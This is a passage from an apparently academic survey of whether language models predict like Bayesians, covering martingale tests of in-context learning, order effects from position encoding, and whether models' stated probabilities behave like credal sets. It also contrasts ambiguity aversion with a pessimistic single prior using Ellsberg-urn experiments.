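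| Model | Best γ before instruction tuning | Best γ after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 (8.4 flips) | 0.47 (1.9 flips) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 (2.0 flips) | 0.31 (1.4 flips) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 (3.2 flips) | 0.91 (11.2 flips) |

Even the model with the longest memory behaves as if it had seen about 11 flips. Instruction tuning shortens the memory in only two of the three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, though Gupta and colleagues say it generally does.

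Discounting makes predictions depend on the order of the flips. With γ = 0.5 and starting weights of 1, the predicted probability of heads is 0.47 after three heads and then a tail, but 0.91 after a tail and then three heads. Ordinary counting gives 0.67 for both. Yet the rule has the martingale property. From 0.47, a head moves the prediction to 0.73 and a tail to 0.23, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities of 0.47 and 0.53, is 0.47. A model that follows this rule would therefore pass a martingale test without predicting from any single prior over fixed coins.

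Discounting may be reasonable here, since the coin in this experiment did change. A Bayesian whose prior allows for changing coins would also give recent flips more weight. The fit doesn't show whether the models had such a prior or neglected distant parts of the prompt.

*BayesBench* (2026) tested models on 100 flips of a coin with a fixed 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads, and scored them against (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of heads in n flips. Predictions generally moved in the right direction. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, which a strong prior in favour of fair coins would explain. Larger models often went too far towards 0% or 100%, for at least two possible reasons. Their prior may favour very biased coins. Or they may be choosing the likelier side, because the task is to predict the next flip and anyone who knows that a coin lands heads 75% of the time should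 always predict heads. The probability of the reply "heads" would then reflect that choice rather than the model's estimate, and a model with an accurate estimate would look overconfident.

### Recovering the prior

If a model predicts coin flips from a single prior over the coin's bias, some of its predictions determine others. Suppose it gives heads a probability of 0.70 before any flip and 0.80 after one head. By the martingale property, its prediction after one tail, x, must satisfy 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × x = 0.70, so x ≈ 0.47. A Beta(1.4, 0.6) prior, which acts like 1.4 heads and 0.6 tails seen in advance, gives all three predictions. If the model instead answers 0.65 after a tail, no single prior over coins with a fixed bias can produce its answers.

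*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) studies quantities more complex than coin flips. It questions GPT-4 in a chain, using each answer to write the next question.

1. Start from an arbitrary hypothesis, such as a life expectancy.
2. Generate data from the current hypothesis.
3. Give the model the data and record its new estimate as the next hypothesis.
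4. Repeat. The estimates at the end of many chains (100 in these experiments) should look like draws from the prior.

For example, suppose a Bayesian thinks a coin is heads-biased (90% heads) with probability 0.7 and tails-biased (10% heads) with probability 0.3. In each round she sees one toss of the current coin and names a coin at random according to her posterior, and the coin she names is tossed in the next round. If the chain starts with the tails-biased coin, the chance that she names the heads-biased one is 0.28 in the first round, then 0.45, 0.55 and 0.61. It approaches 0.70, her prior probability for the heads-biased coin, whichever coin the chain starts with.

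But the method assumes that the model updates by Bayes' rule and samples its answers from the posterior. A model that did neither would normally still settle into a stable pattern of answers, because repeatedly applying any fixed rule for turning one answer into the next tends to produce one. Convergence is therefore not evidence that the pattern is the model's prior, and an experimenter would need to check that separately.

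*AutoElicit* (2024) describes a method that can provide such a check when a model predicts from patient records or similar tables. The experimenter tells the model what kind of formula to use, such as a linear one, and asks for its predictions at many inputs. Fitting the formula to those predictions gives one sample of the model's implicit parameters, and repeating the process gives a distribution over them. Doing this without and then with examples in the prompt gives a prior and a posterior, and the experimenter can check whether Bayes' rule turns one into the other. She can also compare the implicit prior with the one the model states when asked. The method assumes that the model really uses a formula of the chosen kind. If it doesn't, the resulting errors can look like errors in updating.

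### Testing the martingale property

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran a more direct test using generated text. They gave a model some observations, let it generate more, and checked whether its predictions drifted. To show why drift matters, they describe a drug company that uses a language model to fill in the results of patients who have not yet finished a trial. If filling in these results changes the expected result, the model has created apparent knowledge without any new data.

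They computed three statistics from the generated sequences. J is the number of sequences generated from the same observations and m is their length.

- Drift is the average of the first half of a sequence minus the average of the second half. It should be close to zero.
- Unequal correlation compares the relation between a generated value and the next one with its relation to a later one. These should be equal, because the next value and a later one have the same distribution given the past.
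- Spread is the range that contains the middle half of the J estimates, with one estimate per sequence. It measures epistemic uncertainty, and should halve when the number of observations quadruples.

The spread of generated sequences can distinguish beliefs that lead to the same single prediction. After three heads in four tosses, someone with a uniform prior and someone certain that the coin has a 2/3 chance of heads both predict heads with probability 2/3. If they continue the sequence indefinitely, the certain person's sequences all settle at a heads share of 2/3, while the other person's settle at different shares, with a standard deviation of 0.18. These shares follow the posterior distribution, which is not a credal set because it weights the possible coins by probability.

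In a finite test, sampling noise makes even a perfect Bayesian's results deviate from zero. Falck and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on a reference Bayesian model, which had a uniform prior in the coin experiment. They counted a language model as failing if its drift or unequal correlation fell outside the reference's 95% interval. They argued that the choice of prior hardly matters with this much data. In one setting, replacing the uniform prior with one equivalent to one imaginary head and eleven tails moved the intervals by about 0.0001.

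The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3 (2.7 and 170 billion weights), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all from 2023 or earlier. Only some of the tests included GPT-4, because of its cost and access limits.

| Experiment | Data in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of "1" | most models passed when they generated half as many flips as they had seen; more failed when they generated twice as many |
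| Bell curve | numbers with mean −1, 0 or 1 and variance 1 | with mean −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed; with mean 0, models often passed on short sequences |
| Patients | fever and diagnosis, with a 70% chance of disease given fever and 30% without | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the reference |

The models generally did well on short runs of coin flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. When Falck and colleagues let the open models generate ten times as many flips as they had seen, the share of 1s kept rising slowly. GPT-3.5 did not drift in the bell-curve test, but the numbers it generated had a variance of 0.71, which is too low. A Bayesian who knows that the variance is 1 must predict a variance of at least 1, because her uncertainty about the mean adds to it.

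As observations accumulated, the uncertainty of GPT-3 (170 billion weights) and Mistral-7B shrank at closest to the Bayesian rate. The uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident with few observations. A strong prior near the truth could explain that overconfidence, but not the excess uncertainty with many observations. Falck and colleagues take this to suggest that even an unusual prior would not fit.

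They suggest that instruction tuning may make things worse, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models tested, generally did worst. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 coin sequences or 5,000 patient sequences brought it closer to the martingale property, but it still failed some of the tests.

If a model has a small chance of straying from the task at each step, the chance that it strays at least once grows with the length of the sequence. With a 1% chance per step, the probability reaches 63% after 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore based their conclusions mainly on short sequences and removed outlying ones. Even so, some of the late failures may be occasional errors by a model that otherwise predicts from a single prior.

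*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) extends the method to decisions, with a version for transformers trained on bandit tasks. This version compares the probability the transformer currently gives each action with the average probability it gives that action after generating more actions and rewards.

### Position encoding and the order of examples

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) give the most developed reply in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that language models are not exact Bayesians, because reordering the same examples changes the predictions. They argue that the useful measure of this departure is how much it increases log loss, and that the increase is small.

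Their main theorem splits the loss from using one ordering into the distance between the Bayesian prediction and the model's average prediction over all orderings, and the extra loss from using a single ordering instead of that average. Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 2/3, and the model gives 0.80 with the flips in one order and 0.50 in another. The expected losses of these two predictions are about 0.07 and 0.08 bits higher than that of the Bayesian prediction. The expected loss of their average, 0.65, is less than 0.001 bits higher. A model's average prediction can therefore be close to the Bayesian one even when its prediction for each ordering is not.

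To find the source of the order effect, Chlon and colleagues altered the position encoding, which gives a transformer each token's position in the text. When they restarted the position numbers at each example in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, the variance of the predictions across orderings fell by a factor of about 21. In a control task where the first example really was special, the same change raised the log loss from 0.12 to 0.66. They also trained small transformers from scratch on coin flips. The order of the flips made a difference with each of four common position encodings, but without position encoding it made none beyond rounding error.

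They then compared Qwen2.5-7B's order-averaged predictions with two references: the observed frequency, and a Bayesian prediction that adds half an imaginary head and half an imaginary tail to the counts. For three heads in four tosses, the observed frequency gives a probability of heads of 0.75 and the Bayesian prediction gives 0.70. With four tosses in the prompt, the model was 0.011 bits from the Bayesian prediction and 0.134 bits closer to it than to the observed frequency. With 256 tosses the two references nearly coincide, so the close match there (0.002 bits) can't show that the model is Bayesian. The results also don't show which prior the model had, because a uniform prior fitted about equally well for most sequence lengths.

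This reply answers part of Falck and colleagues' case by explaining why the order of the examples matters and showing that averaging nearly removes the error in simple tasks. But Chlon and colleagues' main experiments score predictions for data supplied in the prompt, whereas the martingale tests use data that the model generates. Falck and colleagues also shuffled the observed data before generating each sequence, so their drift results already average over orderings of the observations, and they still found violations. Position encoding could still affect the generated data, whose order the model determines.

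*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) instead treats the order effect as a problem to fix. It calls dependence on token position a clear violation of exchangeability, and tries to restore the Bayesian assumption by encouraging order-independent generation and filtering out generated data that break the assumption.

An experimenter who gets probabilities of 0.80 and 0.50 for heads from two orderings shouldn't treat the range between them as a credal set. Most of that range would come from the position encoding, and it would exist even if the model had been trained on one prior.

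### Drift that settles down

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test from artificial data to multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers kept in the prompt, and tracked the probability of each option. The average probabilities drifted during roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. The drift violates the martingale property, but Kim and colleagues interpret it as a temporary phase before the model reaches a coherent belief.

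Starting the list with a few answers obtained by asking the question separately each time reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions match its later ones. On a set of common-sense questions, asking once gave 78% accuracy. Repeated answering gave 50% without starting answers and 78% with five.

Less drift did not always mean better probabilities. On the same questions, the calibration error was 0.107 when the model was asked once, 0.197 with repeated answering from five starting answers, and 0.067 when fine-tuning was added to repeated answering. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian prediction but not sufficient for good calibration. They also acknowledge that a stable average does not prove the property holds. A repetitive list of answers would also have a stable average, whatever the model's initial belief.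 The fall to 50% shows that the settled belief can be worse than the initial one.

### What a pass or a failure implies for sets

A model that passes these tests behaves as if it had a single prior, so a set of priors isn't needed to explain its predictions. But the tests can't rule out a set, because someone who always reports the middle of her set can make the same predictions as someone with a single prior.

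Failing the martingale test doesn't show that a model has a set of priors either. Each prior in a credal set over fixed coins has the martingale property, so holding the set doesn't by itself produce drift. Drift could arise if the predictor switched between members. Suppose her set contains every prior that carries the weight of two imaginary tosses. After three heads in four tosses she reports her highest probability of heads, 5/6, and after the fifth toss she reports her lowest, which is 4/7 if it lands heads and 3/7 if it lands tails. Using the 5/6 she reported, her expected next prediction is about 0.55, far below 5/6. But a model that has one prior and makes errors, or one whose predictions depend on position, would drift as well. To attribute the failure to a set, an experimenter would have to identify the members and show that each is coherent and that the switching follows some rule.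 Falck and colleagues' results don't establish any of this.

A model that fails still has a single distribution over texts, but that distribution does not describe independent tosses of a fixed coin. It may describe a changing coin or nothing sensible. It takes separate tests to determine whether a language model's stated beliefs form a set.

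## Whether a language model's stated beliefs form a set

A language model has a single distribution over the next token, but its replies can look as if they came from a set of probabilities. It may state a range, such as "between 40% and 70%", give different figures when a user repeats or rewords a question, or answer with a word such as "likely", which could mean 60% or 90%.

If a model's stated beliefs form a set, the set should be able to affect its choices. Suppose a woman gives rain a probability between 0.4 and 0.7 and follows maxmin expected utility, so she ranks bets by their lowest expected utility over that range. Winning a prize if it rains is worth as much to her as a known 0.4 chance of the prize, so 0.4 is her matching probability for rain. Her matching probability for dry weather is 0.3, and the two sum to 0.7. They sum to 1 for anyone with a single probability, but also for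 someone who holds the same range and bets by its midpoint, so a sum of 1 does not rule out a set.

### Reported probabilities and decisions

A stated range of probabilities is unlikely to guide a model's choices if a single stated probability does not. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition, and ask it for a diagnosis in a separate conversation. They set two criteria for calling the reported probability a belief.

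- Sufficiency: among patients with the same reported probability, the model's action should carry no further information about who is ill. Suppose a model reports 0.3 for 100 patients and diagnoses 40 of them. If those 40 turn out to be ill more often than the other 60, its decisions use information that the reported figure leaves out.
- Monotonicity: as the reported probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill.

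They prove that a model meets both conditions exactly when its behaviour matches that of a chooser who holds the reported probability and picks the chance q(a) of each action a to maximise

Σ q(a) · EU(a) − C(q),

where EU(a) is the expected utility of a under that probability and C is a convex cost that allows for errors and random choice. The tester doesn't need to know the utilities.

A model could meet the conditions without maximising expected utility. Yamin and colleagues note, citing Fudenberg and colleagues (2015), that the choosers who meet them include ambiguity-averse ones who maximise their worst-case expected utility over a set of scenarios. Those scenarios concern the utility function, not the probability of illness, but a maxmin chooser with a credal set could pass too. If her range always extends 0.1 either side of the probability she reports, her choices depend only on that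 probability and move in step with it.

The tests covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever and colic in infants, with 200 patient descriptions for each and five repetitions. The language model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The table averages the results over the four tasks. Its second column shows how much better a statistical model predicted illness when it used the language model's action as well as its reported probability. The last two columns show how much reported probabilities varied for the same question, and how much they moved when the prompt added that squared error would determine the score.

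| Model | Error reduction from adding the action | Standard deviation, same prompt | Typical difference, altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.097 | 0.218 |

All 16 pairs of model and task failed the sufficiency test, and recalibrating the reported probabilities did not help. Monotonicity held strictly in nine pairs, held weakly in six, and failed in one, Llama on the fever task. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the reported probabilities are imperfect but informative summaries, and that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models.

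A set of probabilities could cause a failure of sufficiency, but only if the set's width carried information about who was ill. Noise in the reports is a simpler cause. Suppose a model's reports average 0.2 for one patient and 0.4 for another, but on one run it reports 0.3 for both. If it diagnoses the second patient more often, its diagnoses distinguish the patients when its reports don't, even though it has a single probability for each. The reports did vary by about 0.1 between runs.

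Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered Llama, GPT and Claude models a series of nine contracts to write Python code, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for an incorrect one. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Every model remained overconfident, stating an average chance above 50% even after repeated failures.

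They then asked whether the decisions were rational given the stated chances. For each level of earnings w, they found the threshold t that best separated accepted from declined contracts, and it predicted nearly all decisions. A rational chooser is indifferent at the threshold, so

t · u(w + 1) + (1 − t) · u(w − 1) = u(w).

With u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1 and a threshold of 0.8 at zero earnings, u(−1) is −4, so losing a dollar is four times as bad as winning one is good. Every model was risk-averse and had a utility that rose with money. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational and that the problem was in the estimates.

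The rising utilities add little to this conclusion. Rearranging the equation gives

t · [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − t) · [u(w) − u(w − 1)],

so utility increases at every step whenever the thresholds lie strictly between 0 and 1. The threshold result is more informative, but a model that accepted every contract would also fit a threshold perfectly. The prompt also asked for the chance and the decision in the same reply, and told the model to decline if it was not confident. The agreement therefore shows that a decision follows a number the model has just written, which is weaker than Yamin and colleagues' test across separate conversations.

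A chooser with a set of probabilities would also show a threshold of 0.8 if she cared only about expected dollars and her lower probability were 0.3 below the one she stated. The model may instead have a single probability that is lower than the one it states. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, while its stated chances fell much less. The data fit risk aversion, a worst-case rule and inflated reports equally well.

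### Stated ranges

A single distribution is enough to give a range for an unknown quantity. Someone with one distribution over next year's rainfall can state a 90% interval by cutting 5% of the probability off each end. An interval from either one distribution or a set should widen when the evidence is thin, as the imprecise Dirichlet model's range does, and stay the same when only the sampling or the phrasing changes.

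Language models' intervals are usually too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for 99% intervals on rough estimation questions and found that the intervals contained the truth 65% of the time. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), which tests numerical forecasts, the best coverage for 90% intervals was 79.1%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epstein and colleagues propose that a model acts as if it sampled from a truncated part of a single inferred distribution and so neglects the tails.

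*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) provides evidence on whether models' stated intervals are stable. The models' 95% intervals for population statistics, such as health measures, contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. Raising the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers, made the intervals wider but did not significantly improve coverage. The width therefore changed even though the question supplied the same evidence. Extra reasoning might legitimately uncover doubts, but then the wider intervals should have contained the truth more often.

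*CausalDS* (2026) is relevant to how models respond to thin evidence, although its agents produced intervals by analysing data rather than simply stating beliefs. As the quality of the measurements fell, the coverage of their 95% intervals dropped from 79% to 29%. Most of the intervals that missed were centred near the right value but too narrow, so the agents did not widen them enough for the poorer data. GPT-6 Astra, a current frontier model, had 46% coverage.

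Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) take a more direct approach in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, using prompts based on the theory of lower and upper probabilities. They argue that methods built for single probabilities fail systematically on ambiguous questions, in-context learning and self-reflection. Better elicitation could make a range more useful to the reader, but it would not by itself show that the range guides the model, because a model asked for two bounds will usually give two numbers. An experimenter would still need to offer the model bets on and against the event and check whether its matching probabilities follow the bounds.

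### Spread across samples and wordings

A user who asks the same question five times may get probabilities of 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. Those answers could be noise around a single belief of 0.3. The noise depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Lowering the temperature to zero removes nearly all the spread, although the model's evidence hasn't changed.

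Differences between wordings should be compared with this noise. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a standard deviation of 0.11 in the medical tasks, so two independent answers would typically differ by about 0.16. Its answers to the original and altered prompts differed by only 0.108, so the change in wording had no detectable effect. Noise alone would make Llama 4 Scout's answers differ by about 0.14, but they differed by 0.218, so the added sentence did change its answers.

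Even when wording really does affect the probability a model reports, the spread of its answers does not work like a set of probabilities. Suppose three wordings of a question lead a model to report 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. A decision-maker whose set runs from 0.2 to 0.6 would have the same set under every wording, and so would make the same decision. A model whose belief changes with the prompt would act on 0.2 in one conversation and 0.6 in another. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat variation between prompt templates as uncertainty that a user can reduce by refining the prompt. That is useful for engineering, but refining a prompt does not add evidence about the event.

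*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) combines variation across prompts, variation across random seeds and calibration error into one score for how unsure a model is about its own evidence, so the score mixes noise with wording effects. In the main experiment, the type of question determined which items counted as highly uncertain, so the results do not show whether a model's spread guides its choices.

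Designers can make the spread among a model's predictions guide its choice of answer by writing a rule that connects the two. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) attaches several adapters, small sets of extra trained weights, to one fixed language model. The adapters' predictions define a credal set, and the system applies interval dominance to rule out candidate answers. It gives a single answer if only one remains and otherwise returns all the remaining answers. If the adapters agree, it picks the most probable answer as usual.

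### Words such as "likely"

When asked for numbers, models interpret uncertainty words much as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on 11 such expressions and found that the models ranked them in the same order as people do. The models differed most from people on "possible".

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, used choices instead. They offered seven models either a known chance of winning $100 or a chance described only by a phrase, such as "likely to win $100". The known chance ran from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points. A model's matching probability for a phrase is the known chance at which it chose each option half the time, found by interpolation. The table gives some of these in percent, beside Belem and colleagues' (2024) figures for people.

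| Phrase | People | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5-Mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95 | 87.9 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| highly likely | 90 | 56.0 | 95.1 | 70.8 | 61.3 |
| likely | 80 | 41.8 | 65.0 | 50.1 | 45.7 |
| possible | 60 | 36.3 | 55.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| unlikely | 25 | 33.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| highly unlikely | 10 | 32.8 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Wang and colleagues describe the mappings as stable in order and broadly in line with human judgments. The order holds for most phrases, but there are large exceptions. For example, Qwen2.5-7B valued "likely" at 4.8% and "unlikely" at 19.9%. The numerical values differ even more than the order. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash usually preferred a known 5% chance to a "possible" win, while Llama-3.1-8B gave every phrase from "possible" down to "highly unlikely" nearly the same value, between 31% and 37%.

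The percentages people assign to opposite phrases add up to roughly 100%, such as 90% for "highly likely" and 10% for "highly unlikely". The models' percentages add up to less than 100% for every pair, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's for "likely" and "unlikely" total 48%. A worst-case rule would produce this pattern. If "likely" covers 50% to 90% and "unlikely" covers 10% to 50%, a chooser who looks only at the bottom of each range values them at 50% and 10%, which total 60%.

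However, both phrases describe a chance of winning, so the models never bet on both sides of one event. A model with a single probability for each phrase would still undervalue both if it treated any vaguely worded offer as poor. The prompt also listed the known chance first, as option K, so a habit of picking that option would lower every figure. Swapping the order of the options and offering bets both on and against the same event would distinguish these explanations.

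Some earlier phrases produced several switching points. With "It's undoubtedly to", for example, Qwen2.5-7B moved back and forth between the options as the known chance rose. If the phrase had a fixed range, maxmin or the midpoint rule would give a single switching point, and Levi's account would allow choices to vary only within the range. Wang and colleagues suspected that the long, awkward wording was the cause and replaced these phrases.

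They also tested whether the phrases work like numbers in more complex choices. Prospect theory, a model of human choice under risk, has parameters for how quickly the value of money flattens, how much probabilities are distorted, and how much losses outweigh equal gains (λ). The researchers estimated all three from 35 pairs of lotteries, sampling each 256 times, and then replaced the stated probabilities with phrases matched to each model. The table shows λ.

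| Model | Numbers only | Phrases in K, gains only | Phrases in K, all lotteries | Phrases in U | Phrases in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.26 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.91 | 1.92 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 2.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 1.34 | 0.95 | 2.01 | 1.82 |

The parameter for the value of money was steadier for most models. Wang and colleagues conclude that models choose differently when words replace equivalent numerical probabilities, but the phrases were not always equivalent. For Qwen2.5-32B, "almost certain" replaced 90% and "somewhat likely" replaced 10%, although the model itself had matched these phrases to 97.5% and 46.1%. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these become 68% and 32%, and the wording of the lottery still made both outcomes sound fairly probable.

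Some of the instability is also unrelated to what the phrases mean. When phrases appeared only in lotteries without losses, Mistral-7B's λ still fell from 0.57 to 0.01, although the lotteries designed to measure it had not changed, so the fall must have come from the fitting procedure or the earlier choices that remained in the prompt. Prospect theory also fitted two of the seven models poorly, including Qwen2.5-14B, even when the lotteries used numbers instead of phrases, so changes in that model's λ may not reflect a stable preference.

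## Telling ambiguity aversion from a pessimistic single prior

A language model that doesn't dislike ambiguity may still bet on red from the 50–50 urn if it gives red from the unknown urn a probability of 0.4. Such a model has a pessimistic single prior, meaning one probability distribution that gives the good outcome of an unknown option a low probability. One choice between two urns therefore can't show ambiguity aversion. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, cite Lo (2000), who showed more generally that no single choice reveals a violation of Savage's axioms unless the experimenter restricts the chooser's possible preferences.

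Risk aversion, another common explanation, fails if the chooser has one prior and expects an even chance. Suppose she thinks the chance of winning is either 0.2 or 0.8, each with probability 1/2. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of the result is 0.16 within each case plus 0.09 between the cases. The total is 0.25, the same as for a bet with a known chance of 0.5. Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, shows that the variance of a win-or-nothing bet depends only on the average chance of winning, whatever the distribution of beliefs. He suggests that some apparent ambiguity aversion may come from people wrongly thinking that unknown odds raise the variance.

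### Bets on both colours

A single prior that is pessimistic about red has to be optimistic about black. To use this, an experimenter varies a known chance of the prize until she finds the chooser's matching probabilities for red and for black, m(red) and m(black), and computes

b = 1 − m(red) − m(black).

| Chooser | m(red) | m(black) | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prior, 0.5 for red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
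| Single prior, 0.4 for red | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Maxmin, red between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Best case only, red between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

A positive b indicates ambiguity aversion, and a negative b a taste for ambiguity. The utility function u doesn't matter because both bets pay the same prize. A known chance m of prize x is worth m · u(x), and a bet on an event with subjective probability p is worth p · u(x), so indifference means m = p for any u.

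The index combines the width of a set with the attitude towards it. Under the alpha-weighted rule, where α is the weight on the worst case,

b = (2α − 1) · (upper probability − lower probability).

A b of 0.2 could come from plain maxmin with a width of 0.2, from α = 0.75 with a width of 0.4, or from α = 0.6 with the full range from 0 to 1. At α = 1/2, b is 0 however wide the set is.

Bets on an event and its opposite can also fail to reveal beliefs that don't fit any probability distribution. Suppose a chooser's matching probabilities for an urn with three colours are 0.4 for each colour and 0.6 for each pair. The values for each colour and its opposite sum to 1, so b is 0. But the values for the three colours sum to 1.2, when they should sum to 1. All her values are too close to 0.5, as if she distinguished too little between likely and unlikely events.

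Baillon and colleagues (2018) proposed two indices for three events that cover all the possibilities. Let m₁ be the average matching probability of the three single events and m₂ the average for the three pairs. Then

b = 1 − m₂ − m₁

a = 3 · (1/3 − (m₂ − m₁)).

The index a measures insensitivity to likelihood. Under any single prior, the probabilities of the three single events sum to 1 and those of the three pairs sum to 2, so the averages m₁ and m₂ are 1/3 and 2/3, and both indices are 0.

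| Chooser | m₁ | m₂ | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prior of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Undervalues every event equally | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Values too close to 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Answers at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

The last row matters for language models because a high value of a may mean that a model barely responds to likelihood or that its answers are mostly noise.

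### Choosing the colour, and the fear of a rigged urn

If the chooser can pick which colour to bet on and has a single prior, she expects to win with probability max(p, 1 − p), where p is her probability for red. This is never below 1/2. A pessimist who gives red a probability of 0.4 bets on black and expects to win 60% of the time.

Kuzmics and colleagues' basic menu uses this fact. It contains a bet on white from a known urn with 49 white balls out of 100, and bets on green and on yellow from an urn with an unknown mix of those two colours. If the chooser believes the stated contents of the known urn, one choice of white rules out any single prior, because green and yellow can't both have a probability of 0.49 or less.

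The argument fails if she suspects that someone will fill the unknown urn after hearing which colour she bet on. A single prior can represent this suspicion if each state specifies which ball would be drawn under each bet.

| State | Ball if she bets on red | Ball if she bets on black | Her probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draw is red whatever she bets | red | red | 0.4 |
| The draw is black whatever she bets | black | black | 0.4 |
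| The urn is rigged against her | black | red | 0.2 |

A bet on red wins only in the top row, and a bet on black only in the middle row. Both matching probabilities are 0.4, so b is 0.2 and she prefers the urn with 49 winning balls. Yet she has one prior and maximises expected utility. To rule this out, the experimenter must make the bottom row impossible, for example by sealing the urn before she names a colour.

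Choosing the colour by tossing a coin, a hedge that Howard Raiffa described in 1961, wins half the time whatever ball is drawn. If the toss comes after the draw, nobody can rig the urn against the bet. Anyone with a single prior and anyone who follows maxmin will prefer the coin bet to the known urn with 49 winning balls.

In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) added this bet to the menu for some participants, with the coin tossed after the draw. Some participants also watched two videos. One explained that the coin bet wins half the time whichever ball comes out. The other explained that once the coin has landed, the chance of winning is unknown again. Each person made one choice, and the table shows the share who bet on white.

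| | No coin bet on the menu | Coin bet on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 45% | 37% |
| After both videos | 58% | 23% |

The videos added no facts about the payoffs, so the changes in people's choices suggest that many had not fully understood the problem. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that explaining the problem moves choices towards what ambiguity models predict, because white became more popular where those models allow it and less popular where they don't. But each cell had only 54 to 60 people, and the fall from 37% to 23% was not quite significant at the 5% level. Even after both videos, 23% chose a bet that no standard ambiguity model allows.

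Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, tested the role of suspicion by changing who fills the urn. In ordinary experiments the experimenter knows or could know the mix, and refusing a bet with someone better informed is often wise. As Chen notes, citing Morris (1997), a person with a single prior can reasonably decline both sides of such a bet. Chen had each participant choose one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to go into the other participants' urns. Participants then chose between betting on a fair coin and betting on a symbol. The symbol bets were more popular in 14 of 16 sessions without incentives, and participants also leaned towards them when their choice of bet determined their payment.

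This result does not show that ambiguity aversion is absent. Participants tended to bet on the symbol they had chosen for others, which suggests that they expected others to choose as they had. A single prior that gives one symbol more than a 1/2 chance predicts this preference for the unknown urn. Chen acknowledges that better perceived odds may have outweighed a small dislike of ambiguity. The paper also reports contrary evidence from Oechssler and Roomets (2015), who found that most subjects were still ambiguity-averse when the urn was filled using an irregular ball-dropping box built by students who did not know its purpose.

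### Two balls of the same colour

Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, removed the choice of colour altogether. A person draws two balls from the same urn, replacing the first before drawing the second, and wins $3 if the colours match. If the share of red balls is p, the chance of winning is

p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2 · (p − 1/2)².

The chance is 1/2 for an even mix, 0.52 for a 60–40 mix and 1 if all the balls are the same colour. The known 50–50 urn gives exactly 1/2, so the unknown urn is never worse.

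Someone who gives red a probability of 0.4 values the unknown urn at 0.52 or more, and someone who gives all 101 mixes equal weight values it at 0.67. Even if a hostile person fills the urn, the worst mix for the bettor is an even one. Under maxmin, the lowest chance over the set is 1/2 if the set includes the even mix and higher if it doesn't, so someone who follows maxmin is either indifferent between the urns or prefers the unknown one.

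Jabarian and Lazarus recruited 880 Americans online and analysed the responses of the 708 who passed their attention checks. For each bet, participants reported the smallest sure amount they would accept instead of playing, using a list of amounts that rose in ten-cent steps.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| One ball from the known urn, own choice of colour | 1/2 | $1.18 |
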